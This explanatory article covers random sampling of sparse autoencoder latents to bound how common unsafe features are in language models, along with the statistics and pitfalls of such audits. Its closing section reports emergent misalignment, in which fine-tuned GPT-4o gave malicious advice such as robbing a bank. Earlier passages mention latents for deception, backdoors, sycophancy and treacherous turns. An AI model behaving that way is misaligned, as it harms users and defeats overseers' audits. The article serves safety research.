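# Random sampling of dictionary features to bound how common unsafe features are

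## Why inspect a sample of a model's features

Random sampling of dictionary features is a method for estimating how common dangerous concepts are among the internal components of a language model. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its parts. Researchers first train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into a large set of units called features. Many features respond to a recognisable topic, and some of these topics are worrying, such as deception, biological weapons or insecure computer code. The largest sets contain tens of millions of features, far more than a team of people can read, but inspecting a few hundred at random can still put an upper limit on the fraction that are unsafe.

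### Activations and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, typically thousands of numbers long, and the next layer takes these lists as its input. The numbers are the model's activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A neuron is roughly one position in the list.

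A single neuron in a language model often stands for more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make it harder to check a model for dangerous concepts, since they have no single meaning to check.

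The most influential explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties, or features, than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often each feature was present. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

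Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature is present with strength 1, the readout along each neighbouring direction is therefore 0.31 even though that neighbour is absent, and the readout along each of the two far directions is −0.81. The network can correct this by subtracting 0.31 from every readout and setting negative results to zero, which leaves 0.69 for the feature that is present and zero for the others. The correction fails when two features 144 degrees apart are present together, because before the subtraction their readouts are only 0.19 each, while the readout for the absent feature between them is 0.62. The scheme is therefore useful only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Many properties of text are that rare. A space with thousands of dimensions also has far more room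 than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

Researchers dispute how far this account holds for real networks. Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model with the best-known polysemantic neurons. Cammarata reports that after some ordinary improvements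 to the model's architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret, and that most neurons in language models of up to trillions of parameters are now understandable too. If that is right, an auditor could sample neurons directly and use the same statistics. However, most attempts to list the concepts in a large language model have used sparse autoencoders.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

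A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one place in the model and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. In slightly simplified notation, their reconstruction of an activation vector $x$ is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

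where $b$ is a fixed offset and $F$ is the number of units. Each unit, or latent, has a direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i(x)$, which is zero when the latent is silent and positive when it fires. The latent computes its activation as a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Training adjusts all the weights so as to minimise the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

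The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises latent activations, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researchers choose, and drives most of them to exactly zero. The researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, with the rest not captured by any latent.

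The complete set of latents is the autoencoder's dictionary. Many papers call its entries features, but *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latents" to distinguish the learned units from the features that the model itself supposedly represents. The distinction matters for sampling because an inspector can draw latents from a numbered list, but no such list exists for model features.

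Latent number 31,164,353 in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is a good example of a feature. Nearly all the passages that activate it most strongly refer to the Golden Gate Bridge, while similar bridges and other tourist attractions activate it more weakly. It also fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on photographs of the bridge, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the latent at ten times its usual maximum while the model answered questions, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This experiment showed that the latent affects the model's output, which can't be assumed because a latent could fire reliably on a topic without influencing anything the model does.

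Not every latent has evidence this good. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites experiments in which an autoencoder's directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A plausible description of when a latent fires is therefore fairly weak evidence that the model uses the corresponding concept.

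### The hope of listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues wanted to undo superposition for a safety reason. Ordinary testing shows how a model behaves only on the inputs tested. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) writes that safety requires claims such as "a model will never lie". He adds that machine learning normally focuses on average behavior over a familiar range of inputs, while the safety concern is worst-case behavior on unfamiliar ones.

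A complete list of features might offer a way round this, because a model is finite even though its possible inputs are practically endless. Suppose that everything the model computes runs through features and circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a particular piece of processing. Someone who had gone through the whole list could then make claims about every feature, and from these argue that no circuit of a certain kind exists. The argument would cover inputs that nobody had thought to test, because it would be based on the model's internals rather than on samples of its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues add that a full list could reveal "unknown unknowns", dangers that no one had thought to look for.

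They expected even a perfectly honest model to have features for deception, because a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour as well. They therefore did not expect to show that a model was safe simply by finding no such features in the list. In a footnote, they suggested the subtler goal of showing that none of the deception features are part of certain specified circuits. They also saw a difficulty in extracting features from a finished network, because one no longer knows how many there are to find. Olah said the whole idea depended on solving both superposition and the problem of scale, and called it vague and highly speculative.

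The leading laboratories have since turned to nearer-term goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team pivoted away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to fully understand a network's mechanisms and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete list of features does not look close, so any assurance dictionaries can give in the meantime has to come from inspecting only some of their features.

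### Why a full reading is out of reach

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. They wrote that these contain "too many features to inspect exhaustively". At five minutes per latent, inspecting the largest dictionary would take about 2.8 million hours, or 1,400 years of full-time work for one person. Skipping the dead latents, which never fired in a test on ten million tokens, would reduce this to about 500 years. The inspection would still cover only one layer of one model, and it would miss the many features of that layer that aren't in the dictionary.

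Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely, so there are more latents to inspect. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest of the three dictionaries corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

The largest dictionaries released publicly in 2025 and 2026 appear to be those in Gemma Scope 2, Google's suite for its Gemma 3 models. They have about one million latents each and are available at four selected layers of every model. Google's model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* generally recommends smaller dictionaries, with 64,000 or 256,000 latents. But the suite covers three sites in every layer, so for a 50-layer model, one dictionary of 256,000 latents per site would come to nearly 40 million latents. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also introduced a suite, for three Qwen3 models of up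 to 8 billion parameters. *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes a single dictionary for several models, partly so that researchers can reuse its descriptions. Its introduction puts the number of latents in the first Gemma Scope release in the millions and assumes that software will have to describe them. Software can label latents in bulk, but its labels contain errors.

With so many latents, researchers usually search for the ones they want. Templeton and colleagues ran prompts about a topic through Claude 3 Sonnet and looked at the latents that fired most strongly. They also looked for latents that fired on every prompt in one set and on none in a contrasting set, examined the neighbours of latents they already knew, and ranked latents by their estimated effect on the model's next word. They found latents for backdoors in code, sycophantic praise, treacherous turns and the development of biological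 weapons this way. *SAFER* (2025) automates more of the search and applies it to a reward model, a network that scores answers while another model is being trained. It selects the latents whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected answers, uses GPT-4o to rate how relevant each is to safety, and keeps those with the top rating of 5.

Searches like these are better for establishing that a dictionary contains a certain kind of latent, but they cannot show how common such latents are. If 40 of the 200 latents found by a search concern deception, the 20% figure describes only the search results, because the search targeted places where deception was likely. A random draw gives every latent in the dictionary the same chance of selection, so researchers can use the latents they have read to draw conclusions about the ones nobody has read.

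### What random samples have measured so far

Researchers have used random selection mainly to find out whether latents are easier to understand than neurons. In Bricken and colleagues' study, team member Adam Jermyn scored both kinds of unit without knowing which was which. Because many polysemantic neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations, the team didn't want to judge units by those alone. They divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals, sampled uniformly from these, and scored each interval separately against the overall hypothesis about the unit. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for the latents' intervals and 0 for the neurons'. A score of 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis, and the team subjectively considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

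For a bound on how common unsafe latents are, the sample size in that study would be at most 162, and smaller excluding the neurons. Rating several intervals from one latent gives more information about that latent but none about the others in the dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, wrote an explanation of each unit and then used that explanation to predict the unit's activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents on average. The researchers also inspected 50 latents and 50 neurons by hand and reached the same conclusion. A sample of 100 is reasonable for comparing averages, but neither this study nor the earlier one measured how many of the sampled latents were dangerous.

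More recent work reports margins of error for its samples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a standard autoencoder with a modified "bypass" version by testing how accurately explanations of their latents identify the texts on which those latents fire. The study resampled the latents 2,000 times to measure how much the result depends on which ones are compared. For the language model Pythia-6.9B, the bypass version's most active or "top" latents scored 0.188 higher (95% interval 0.139 to 0.237) when a Qwen model wrote the explanations, and 0.093 higher (0.049 to 0.138) when a Mistral model wrote them. The two intervals do not overlap, and they account for the choice of latents but not for the choice of explaining model.

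No published study appears to report an upper bound on the fraction of unsafe latents from a random sample. The closest work is probably *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), which uses a dictionary to certify an upper limit on a model's average prediction loss. The procedure fixes a pool of latents using one set of texts, switches off all the others, and measures the loss on fresh texts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far a sample average can be from the true one, then gives a limit for this cut-down model. To extend the limit to the original model, the procedure adds one allowance for the loss caused by the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction and another for new texts that activate latents outside the pool. This method samples texts rather than latents, and its limit doesn't bound the fraction of unsafe latents, because a model can predict text well even if many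 latents in its dictionary are unsafe.

### Three claims about unsafe latents

Inspectors have to decide what counts as an unsafe latent before they draw the sample. This decision needs care. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and a latent that fires on stories about liars may reflect only knowledge about lies. With a criterion in place, an audit could aim at any of three conclusions.

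One aim of an inspection could be to show that few latents are unsafe. This is a claim about prevalence, the fraction of latents in a stated population that meet the criterion. Every latent counts equally, however often it fires. A random sample of latents gives direct evidence about prevalence. However, a small fraction can still be a large number of latents. If one latent in 10,000 is unsafe, a dictionary of 34 million contains about 3,400 unsafe latents.

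Unsafe latents can be a small share of the dictionary and still often affect the model's output. Their effect depends on how often they fire and how much they change the output when they do, and so also on what people use the model for. If a dictionary has a single unsafe latent, the prevalence of unsafe latents is negligible, but that one might fire in every conversation. A thousand latents about obscure poisons might fire on only a handful of texts in a billion.

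The claim that no unsafe latent exists is the closest to what Elhage and Olah had hoped for, though it covers only the features the dictionary has captured. A single counterexample would refute it, and any latent the inspectors have not read could be one. The claim is already false for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary if a latent for developing biological weapons counts as unsafe, because Templeton and colleagues found one there.

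## How a random sample bounds the fraction of unsafe features

To bound the fraction of unsafe latents from a random sample, inspectors first need a numbered list of the latents they could draw, called the sampling frame, and a fixed criterion for what counts as unsafe. The calculations below assume that inspectors correctly judge every latent they read. Real inspectors overlook some unsafe latents, which makes the calculated upper bound too low.

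### When every sampled latent is safe

Let $p$ be the unknown prevalence of unsafe latents in the frame. A single random draw produces a safe latent with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent draws all produce safe ones with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of latents were unsafe, 300 draws would all come up safe about twice in ten million attempts. If 0.1% were unsafe, the same thing would happen 74% of the time. A clean sample of 300 is therefore overwhelming evidence against a prevalence of 5% and hardly any evidence against 0.1%. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the prevalence at which the chance of a clean sample has fallen to 5%:

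$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 safe latents the bound is 0.99%, and for 1,000 it is 0.30%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so $p_U$ is roughly $1-e^{-3/n}$, or about $3/n$ when $n$ is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons using published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

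Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, explain the rule by noting that after no events among $n$ patients, three events among another $n$ would still be quite possible. Inspectors can also use the rule to choose a sample size. To get a bound of 0.1%, they need to sample 3,000 latents and find them all safe. They can expect to succeed only if the true prevalence is well below the target, because even at 0.05%, half the target, a sample of 3,000 has just a 22% chance of containing no unsafe latents.

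Some sources give a larger limit for the same data. Bland (2013), in *Detecting a single event*, uses the proportion at which a clean sample has a probability of 0.025, which is about $3.7/n$, or 0.37% for 1,000 latents. The 0.025 is the usual convention for a two-sided interval, which reserves half of the 5% error for the lower limit. An audit of how common unsafe latents could be needs only an upper limit, so the bounds here are one-sided unless otherwise stated.

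### When some sampled latents are unsafe

Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives it by testing every possible prevalence in turn. Suppose the inspectors found $x$ unsafe latents. For each candidate $p$, they calculate the probability of finding $x$ or fewer. If this is 5% or less, they reject the candidate as too high. The probability falls steadily as $p$ rises, so the candidates that survive run from zero up to a single cut-off, which solves

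$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

With $x=0$, the sum has one term, $(1-p)^n$, and the solution is the bound for a sample with no unsafe latents. With $x=1$, it has a second term, $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, where the factor $n$ counts the possible positions of the unsafe latent in the sample. One unsafe latent in a sample of 1,000 gives a bound of 0.47%. In general, the solution is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $x+1$ and $n-x$, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

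| Unsafe latents found | 100 inspected | 300 inspected | 1,000 inspected | 3,000 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 0.99% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.66% | 1.57% | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.16% | 2.08% | 0.63% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 3.47% | 1.05% | 0.35% |

The upper bound falls below the true prevalence in at most 5% of samples, whatever that prevalence is, and usually in fewer. Suppose a sample has 1,000 latents and the true prevalence is 0.4%. The bound is then wrong only if the sample contains no unsafe latents, because a single one raises it to 0.47%. The probability of drawing a sample with none is 1.8%, so that is the error rate. If the true prevalence is under 0.299%, the bound cannot be wrong, because 0.299% is the lowest bound a sample of 1,000 can give.

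*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion (2013)* describes a trade-off between exact intervals, which never fall short of the stated confidence, and approximate ones. It adds that some regulators insist on exact intervals. Scholz prefers them for rare and undesirable events such as accidents, and unsafe latents seem a similar case. For a sample of 1,000 with no unsafe latents, the one-sided 95% Wilson interval, a popular approximation, gives an upper bound of 0.27%. If the true prevalence were 0.28%, that bound would be wrong 6.1% of the time, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

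The approximation introduces little error when the property is common. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Wilson intervals in *Beyond Token Scale*, which may be the best published example of how to sample a dictionary. They trained several types of sparse autoencoder on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, each with 65,536 latents, and drew 1,000 latents uniformly from each complete dictionary. For each latent, a judge saw ten passages that strongly activated it but wasn't told which type of autoencoder it came from. The latent passed if at least six passages shared a stable concept and no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation, was enough to explain them. In a standard dictionary, 172 latents passed, which gives an interval of about 15 to 20%. In one trained on the average activations of longer stretches of text, 348 passed, which gives about 32 to 38%.

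Wang and colleagues counted meaningful latents, but inspectors could use the same design with a criterion for unsafe ones. They would need the exact bound, because they would hope to find very few.

### Drawing without replacement

The formula $(1-p)^n$ assumes that inspectors could draw the same latent twice. In practice they would not read a latent again, so each draw slightly changes what is left. If a frame of $N$ latents contains $D$ unsafe ones, the probability of a clean sample is

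$$\frac{N-D}{N}\times\frac{N-D-1}{N-1}\times\cdots\times\frac{N-D-n+1}{N-n+1}$$

This is the zero-found case of the hypergeometric distribution. Each safe latent the inspectors remove raises the proportion of unsafe ones among the rest, so the later factors are smaller than the first. The product is therefore smaller than $(1-p)^n$, and a sample with no unsafe latents is slightly stronger evidence than the simpler formula implies. Inspectors who use $3/n$ anyway get a slightly higher upper bound than necessary, which is the cautious direction.

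The simpler formula ignores the fact that each draw removes an item from the population. This makes almost no difference for a large dictionary, since 1,000 draws barely change a population of 34 million. The difference remains small even when the sample is 2% of the population. In Scholz's example, inspectors find 11 defective items in a sample of 50 from a population of 2,500. The exact upper bound on the defective fraction is 33.64%, and the simpler formula gives 33.78%.

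The correction matters for a short frame, such as the latents that fire on one particular set of prompts. If there are 5,000 of these and 1,000 draws are all clean, at most 13 of the 5,000 are unsafe at 95% confidence, compared with 14 under the simpler formula. After 2,500 clean draws, the limit is 4 instead of 5. Scholz gives a similar example with a batch of 200 rocket motors. If engineers test 40 and find no defects, the upper limit is 12 defective motors in the batch, compared with 14 under the simpler formula. For two-sided intervals, Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021) give a fast method that minimizes the average interval length in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*.

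### Why related latents do not spoil the bound

Latents in a dictionary are not independent of one another. Large dictionaries split concepts into many similar latents, such as the eleven for San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet, and unsafe latents may well cluster too. This may seem to undermine a formula that multiplies probabilities.

Similarity between latents does not affect the formula, because the randomness comes from the draw. Imagine a dictionary of 10,000 latents in which 100 are unsafe, all of them near-copies of a single latent about poisons. A random draw has a 1% chance of picking one of the 100. The chance would be the same if the 100 concerned unrelated topics, because every latent is equally likely to be drawn. Bartroff and colleagues explain that the distribution of the number of special items (here, unsafe latents) in a simple random sample depends only on the population size,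 the sample size and the number of special items in the population.

Clusters do matter if inspectors sample whole clusters. Suppose a dictionary consists of clusters of 100 similar latents, and inspectors pick ten clusters at random and read all 1,000 latents in them. If every latent in a tenth of the clusters is unsafe and the rest are safe, the prevalence is 10%, yet the inspectors will miss every unsafe latent 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10}$ is 0.35. Although they read 1,000 latents, they made only ten random draws, and ten clean draws give an upper bound of 26% on the prevalence.

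Inspectors can also sample from several dictionaries. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders (2024)*, raters judged the interpretability of 150 random latents from the language model Pythia-2.8B, five from each of 30 dictionaries. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which dictionary each came from. If a safety audit with this design found nothing unsafe, the five latents from any one dictionary would show only that at most 45% of that dictionary's latents are unsafe. All 150 together would bound the average unsafe fraction across the 30 dictionaries at 2.0%. This pooled bound is valid even if the dictionaries differ, because for a given average, a sample with no unsafe latents is most likely when every dictionary has the same unsafe fraction.

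### Confidence and belief

The 95% in a 95% confidence bound describes the sampling procedure. If many teams drew separate random samples from the same dictionary, at least 95% of them would calculate a bound at or above the true prevalence. A bound of 0.30% therefore does not mean that the prevalence has a 95% probability of being below 0.30%. To assign a probability to the prevalence, inspectors need a Bayesian calculation. They start with a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believed before sampling, and update it with the results to get a posterior.

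A uniform prior treats every prevalence from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, if none of the $n$ sampled latents is unsafe, the posterior puts 95% of its probability below about $3/(n+1)$. The rule of three gives $3/n$, so for 1,000 latents the two bounds differ by about 0.000003.

The agreement depends on that prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that statisticians use several priors meant to be neutral, which give very different limits after a clean sample. For example, the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0% and 100%, and for 1,000 safe latents it gives a limit of 0.19% instead of 0.30%. Winkler and colleagues also doubt that such priors are reasonable for rare events, since they give even odds that the rate is above 50%.

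In an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. Doctors know that the old agent causes a reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a reworking of the example uses a prior centred on that rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. The upper limit after the 167 patients then drops to 0.11%. Most of the improvement comes from the prior, so the lower limit is only as good as the comparison with the old agent, and nobody has a similar record for unsafe latents.

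Some inspectors might also believe, before sampling, that there is a real chance that the dictionary contains no unsafe latents at all. Suppose they give this a probability of 50% and spread the other 50% uniformly over all positive values. After $n$ safe latents, the probability of exactly zero is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5/(n+1)}=\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

The probability that the prevalence is exactly zero passes 95% after only 19 latents with none unsafe, and reaches 99.9% after 1,000. Nearly all of the evidence is against high prevalences, which few people would have expected anyway, so the sample only appears to show that the dictionary is completely safe. The confidence bound never supports that conclusion. If the alternative to zero is instead a prevalence of one in 100,000, a clean sample of 1,000 is almost equally likely either way, and the probability of zero rises only from 50% to about 50.25%.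 If a targeted search has already found an unsafe latent in the dictionary, it would be a mistake to put any weight on exactly zero.

Winkler and colleagues still prefer the Bayesian approach, partly because a cautious bound can mislead when used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Setting the false-positive rate at its rule-of-three limit overstated it, which made the chance that she had the disorder look too low, at 1.8%. A prior based on medical advice gave 5.3%.

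This is a good reason not to treat an upper bound as a best estimate. But the confidence bound is useful in a published audit because it does not depend on the auditors' prior beliefs. If it did, a company already sure of its model could get a low figure mainly from its own optimism.

### Choices after the sample

The 5% error rate holds only if the inspectors would have followed the same procedure whatever they found. Changing the criterion after seeing the sample is perhaps the most tempting way to break this condition. Suppose three of 1,000 sampled latents meet the criterion, which gives a bound of 0.77%. The inspectors then decide that all three only represent knowledge about deception, narrow the criterion to exclude them, and report a bound of 0.30% from a sample with no unsafe latents. Even if they are right about the three latents, they have fitted the new criterion to this sample.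 With enough freedom to revise the criterion, they could get a count of zero in any sample from any dictionary. If the narrower criterion is better, they can apply it to a fresh random sample.

Lowering the confidence level also reduces the upper bound. Finding one unsafe latent in a sample of 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.47% at 95% confidence, but inspectors who wanted to report 0.30% could do so by lowering the confidence to 80%. Scholz warns against doing this and mentions having seen engineers try it.

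Inspectors may also leave out latents they find hard to judge. If they draw 150, set aside nine and find the other 141 safe, the bound appears to be 2.1%. In the worst case, all nine are unsafe and the bound rises to about 10%. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping every sampled latent in the denominator.

The decision to stop sampling also matters. Suppose that the true prevalence is exactly 1% and that inspectors want a bound below 1%. They have a 5% chance of getting one from a clean sample of 299, meaning one with no unsafe latents. If they find one unsafe latent, they could continue to 473, where one is few enough to give such a bound. With two they could continue to 628, and with three to 773. A team that had planned any one of these sample sizes would get a bound just under 1% from the same result. But inspectors who stop at whichever of these results comes first will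 report a false bound about 11% of the time. Discarding a bad sample and starting again is worse, since five attempts at a clean sample of 300 give a 22% chance of getting at least one.

Inspectors can legitimately stop early if they choose the stopping rule beforehand and calculate the bound for that rule. Scholz gives the formula for sampling until a set number of defects is found. If inspectors plan to stop at the first unsafe latent and find it on draw 1,000, the bound is 0.30%. If they instead plan to read 1,000 latents and find one unsafe, the bound is 0.47%. Two teams following these plans could read identical latents and still get different bounds, because a confidence bound also depends on which other results the plan would have allowed. A Bayesian calculation would give both teams the same answer if they reported every latent they read.

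The more kinds of unsafe latent inspectors look for, the more likely a sample is to miss at least one by chance. Suppose they look for ten kinds, each with a prevalence of 0.3%. In a sample of 1,000 latents, any one kind has a 5% chance of not appearing, and the chance that at least one is missing is about 40%. If the inspectors report a bound only for a missing kind, that bound will look better than it should.

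The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the bounds. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome (2015)* uses it to combine two hypergeometric intervals, giving each half the total error. With ten categories, each bound gets 0.5%, and the limit for a category with no unsafe latents in the sample rises from 0.30% to 0.53%, a modest increase for ten bounds that hold together. If the sample contains no unsafe latents in any category, inspectors do not need the correction, because they can treat all ten categories as one criterion and the 0.30% bound on the total also applies to each category.

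### Drawing from the wrong list

A random sample bounds the unsafe fraction only for the list it was drawn from. Many easily browsed collections of latents include only those that someone chose for their clear or interesting descriptions. If such a collection held 20,000 latents from a dictionary of one million, a random sample of 1,000 with no unsafe latents would bound the unsafe fraction of the collection at 0.30%, but would not bound the fraction among the other 980,000. A list from a targeted search, such as the one in *SAFER*, has the same limitation and probably overstates the prevalence in the whole dictionary.

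Reasonable research decisions can also introduce selection. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* examines dictionaries for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. The researchers first compared latents that fired often and found almost none that were clearly interpretable. They then switched to latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, removed duplicates, and sampled 150, of which 141 passed a further screen. They scored each latent by whether a judge could pick out the one example in five that did not belong, and required at least 50% accuracy to count it as interpretable. A weaker criterion in their published code would have counted 61 of the 141 as interpretable.

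The researchers disclose these choices, which suit a study of how interpretability varies. A safety audit with the same sampling frame would cover only the middle band of frequencies. It would not bound the fraction of unsafe features among the rarest fifth of latents or the most active two fifths.

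## Why the bound cannot exclude a rare unsafe feature

Even when inspectors sample from the right list, a dictionary with a low bound can still contain many unsafe latents. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the latents in their largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were dead, which leaves roughly 12 million live ones. If inspectors sample 1,000 of these and find none unsafe, the upper bound is 0.30%, so the dictionary could still contain about 36,000 unsafe latents.

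The dictionary could also contain just ten unsafe latents. Each would have a 1 in 12,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 0.08%. If 1,200 teams each read 1,000 random latents, only about one team would find an unsafe one. The other teams would get the same result as from a dictionary with no unsafe latents.

### The cost of excluding a few latents

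Suppose that $D$ of the $N$ latents are unsafe and that inspectors read $n$ at random. The sample is clean only if all $D$ are among the $N-n$ latents that nobody reads. A single unsafe latent goes unread with probability $1-n/N$. When $D$ is small, the chance that all of them go unread is very close to

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{D}$$

Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean inspections needed to exclude $D$ or more unsafe latents at 95% confidence:

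$$n = N\left(1-0.05^{1/D}\right)$$

The table applies the formula to 12 million live latents. The last column assumes five minutes per latent and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Unsafe latents to exclude | As a fraction | Clean inspections needed | Share of live latents | Years of work for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.25% | 1.2 |
| 120 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 296,000 | 2.5% | 12 |
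| 12 or more | 1 in a million | 2.65 million | 22% | 110 |
| 2 or more | 1 in 6 million | 9.3 million | 78% | 390 |
| 1 or more | 1 in 12 million | 11.4 million | 95% | 475 |

At first, lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many inspections. The number then grows more slowly because fewer features remain uninspected. By the rule of three, a bound of one in a million would take 3 million inspections, but sampling without replacement reduces that by about 350,000.

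The last row doesn't depend on any approximation. A single unsafe latent could be anywhere in the list, so inspectors must read 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of reading it. A better statistical formula would not change this. Software can read latents much faster than people can, but a program that overlooks more than 5% of unsafe latents would have less than a 95% chance of catching the unsafe one even after reading the whole list.

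### Whether ten latents can matter

The bound cannot exclude a rare unsafe feature, which matters because a handful of latents can change how a model behaves. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The team further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on a narrow set of 6,000 bad examples, which were either insecure code or incorrect advice on a subject such as health, law or car maintenance. The model then began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. After training on bad car advice, for example, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

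Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They ran the models from before and after the extra training on 44 prompts chosen to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then tested the top 1,000, rather than a random sample, by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations while it writes. They took the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried each at a range of strengths, allowing at most 10% of answers to become incoherent. Ten latents remained.

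The strongest of the ten is called the "toxic persona" latent. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestrained character. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this latent made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed the misalignment. The change in its activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the latent was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero.

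Ten latents out of 2.1 million is about five in a million. A random sample of 1,000 from this dictionary would have had a 0.5% chance of including any of the ten, and a 0.05% chance of including the toxic persona latent. The inspectors would most likely have found no unsafe latents and reported an upper bound of 0.30%, or about 6,300 latents. That bound would have been correct, but the inspectors would have learned nothing about the ten latents that mattered. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten, they would have had to inspect about 544,000 latents.

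The count of ten reflects where the researchers stopped, and they never steered with the other 2.1 million latents. Steering also shows what a latent can do when someone artificially activates it, which may be more than it does in ordinary use. The suppression result is better evidence because it shows that the misaligned models depended to some extent on these directions. Several of the ten also have harmless descriptions, such as "first person narrative" and "understatement", so an inspector who found them might well have judged them safe.

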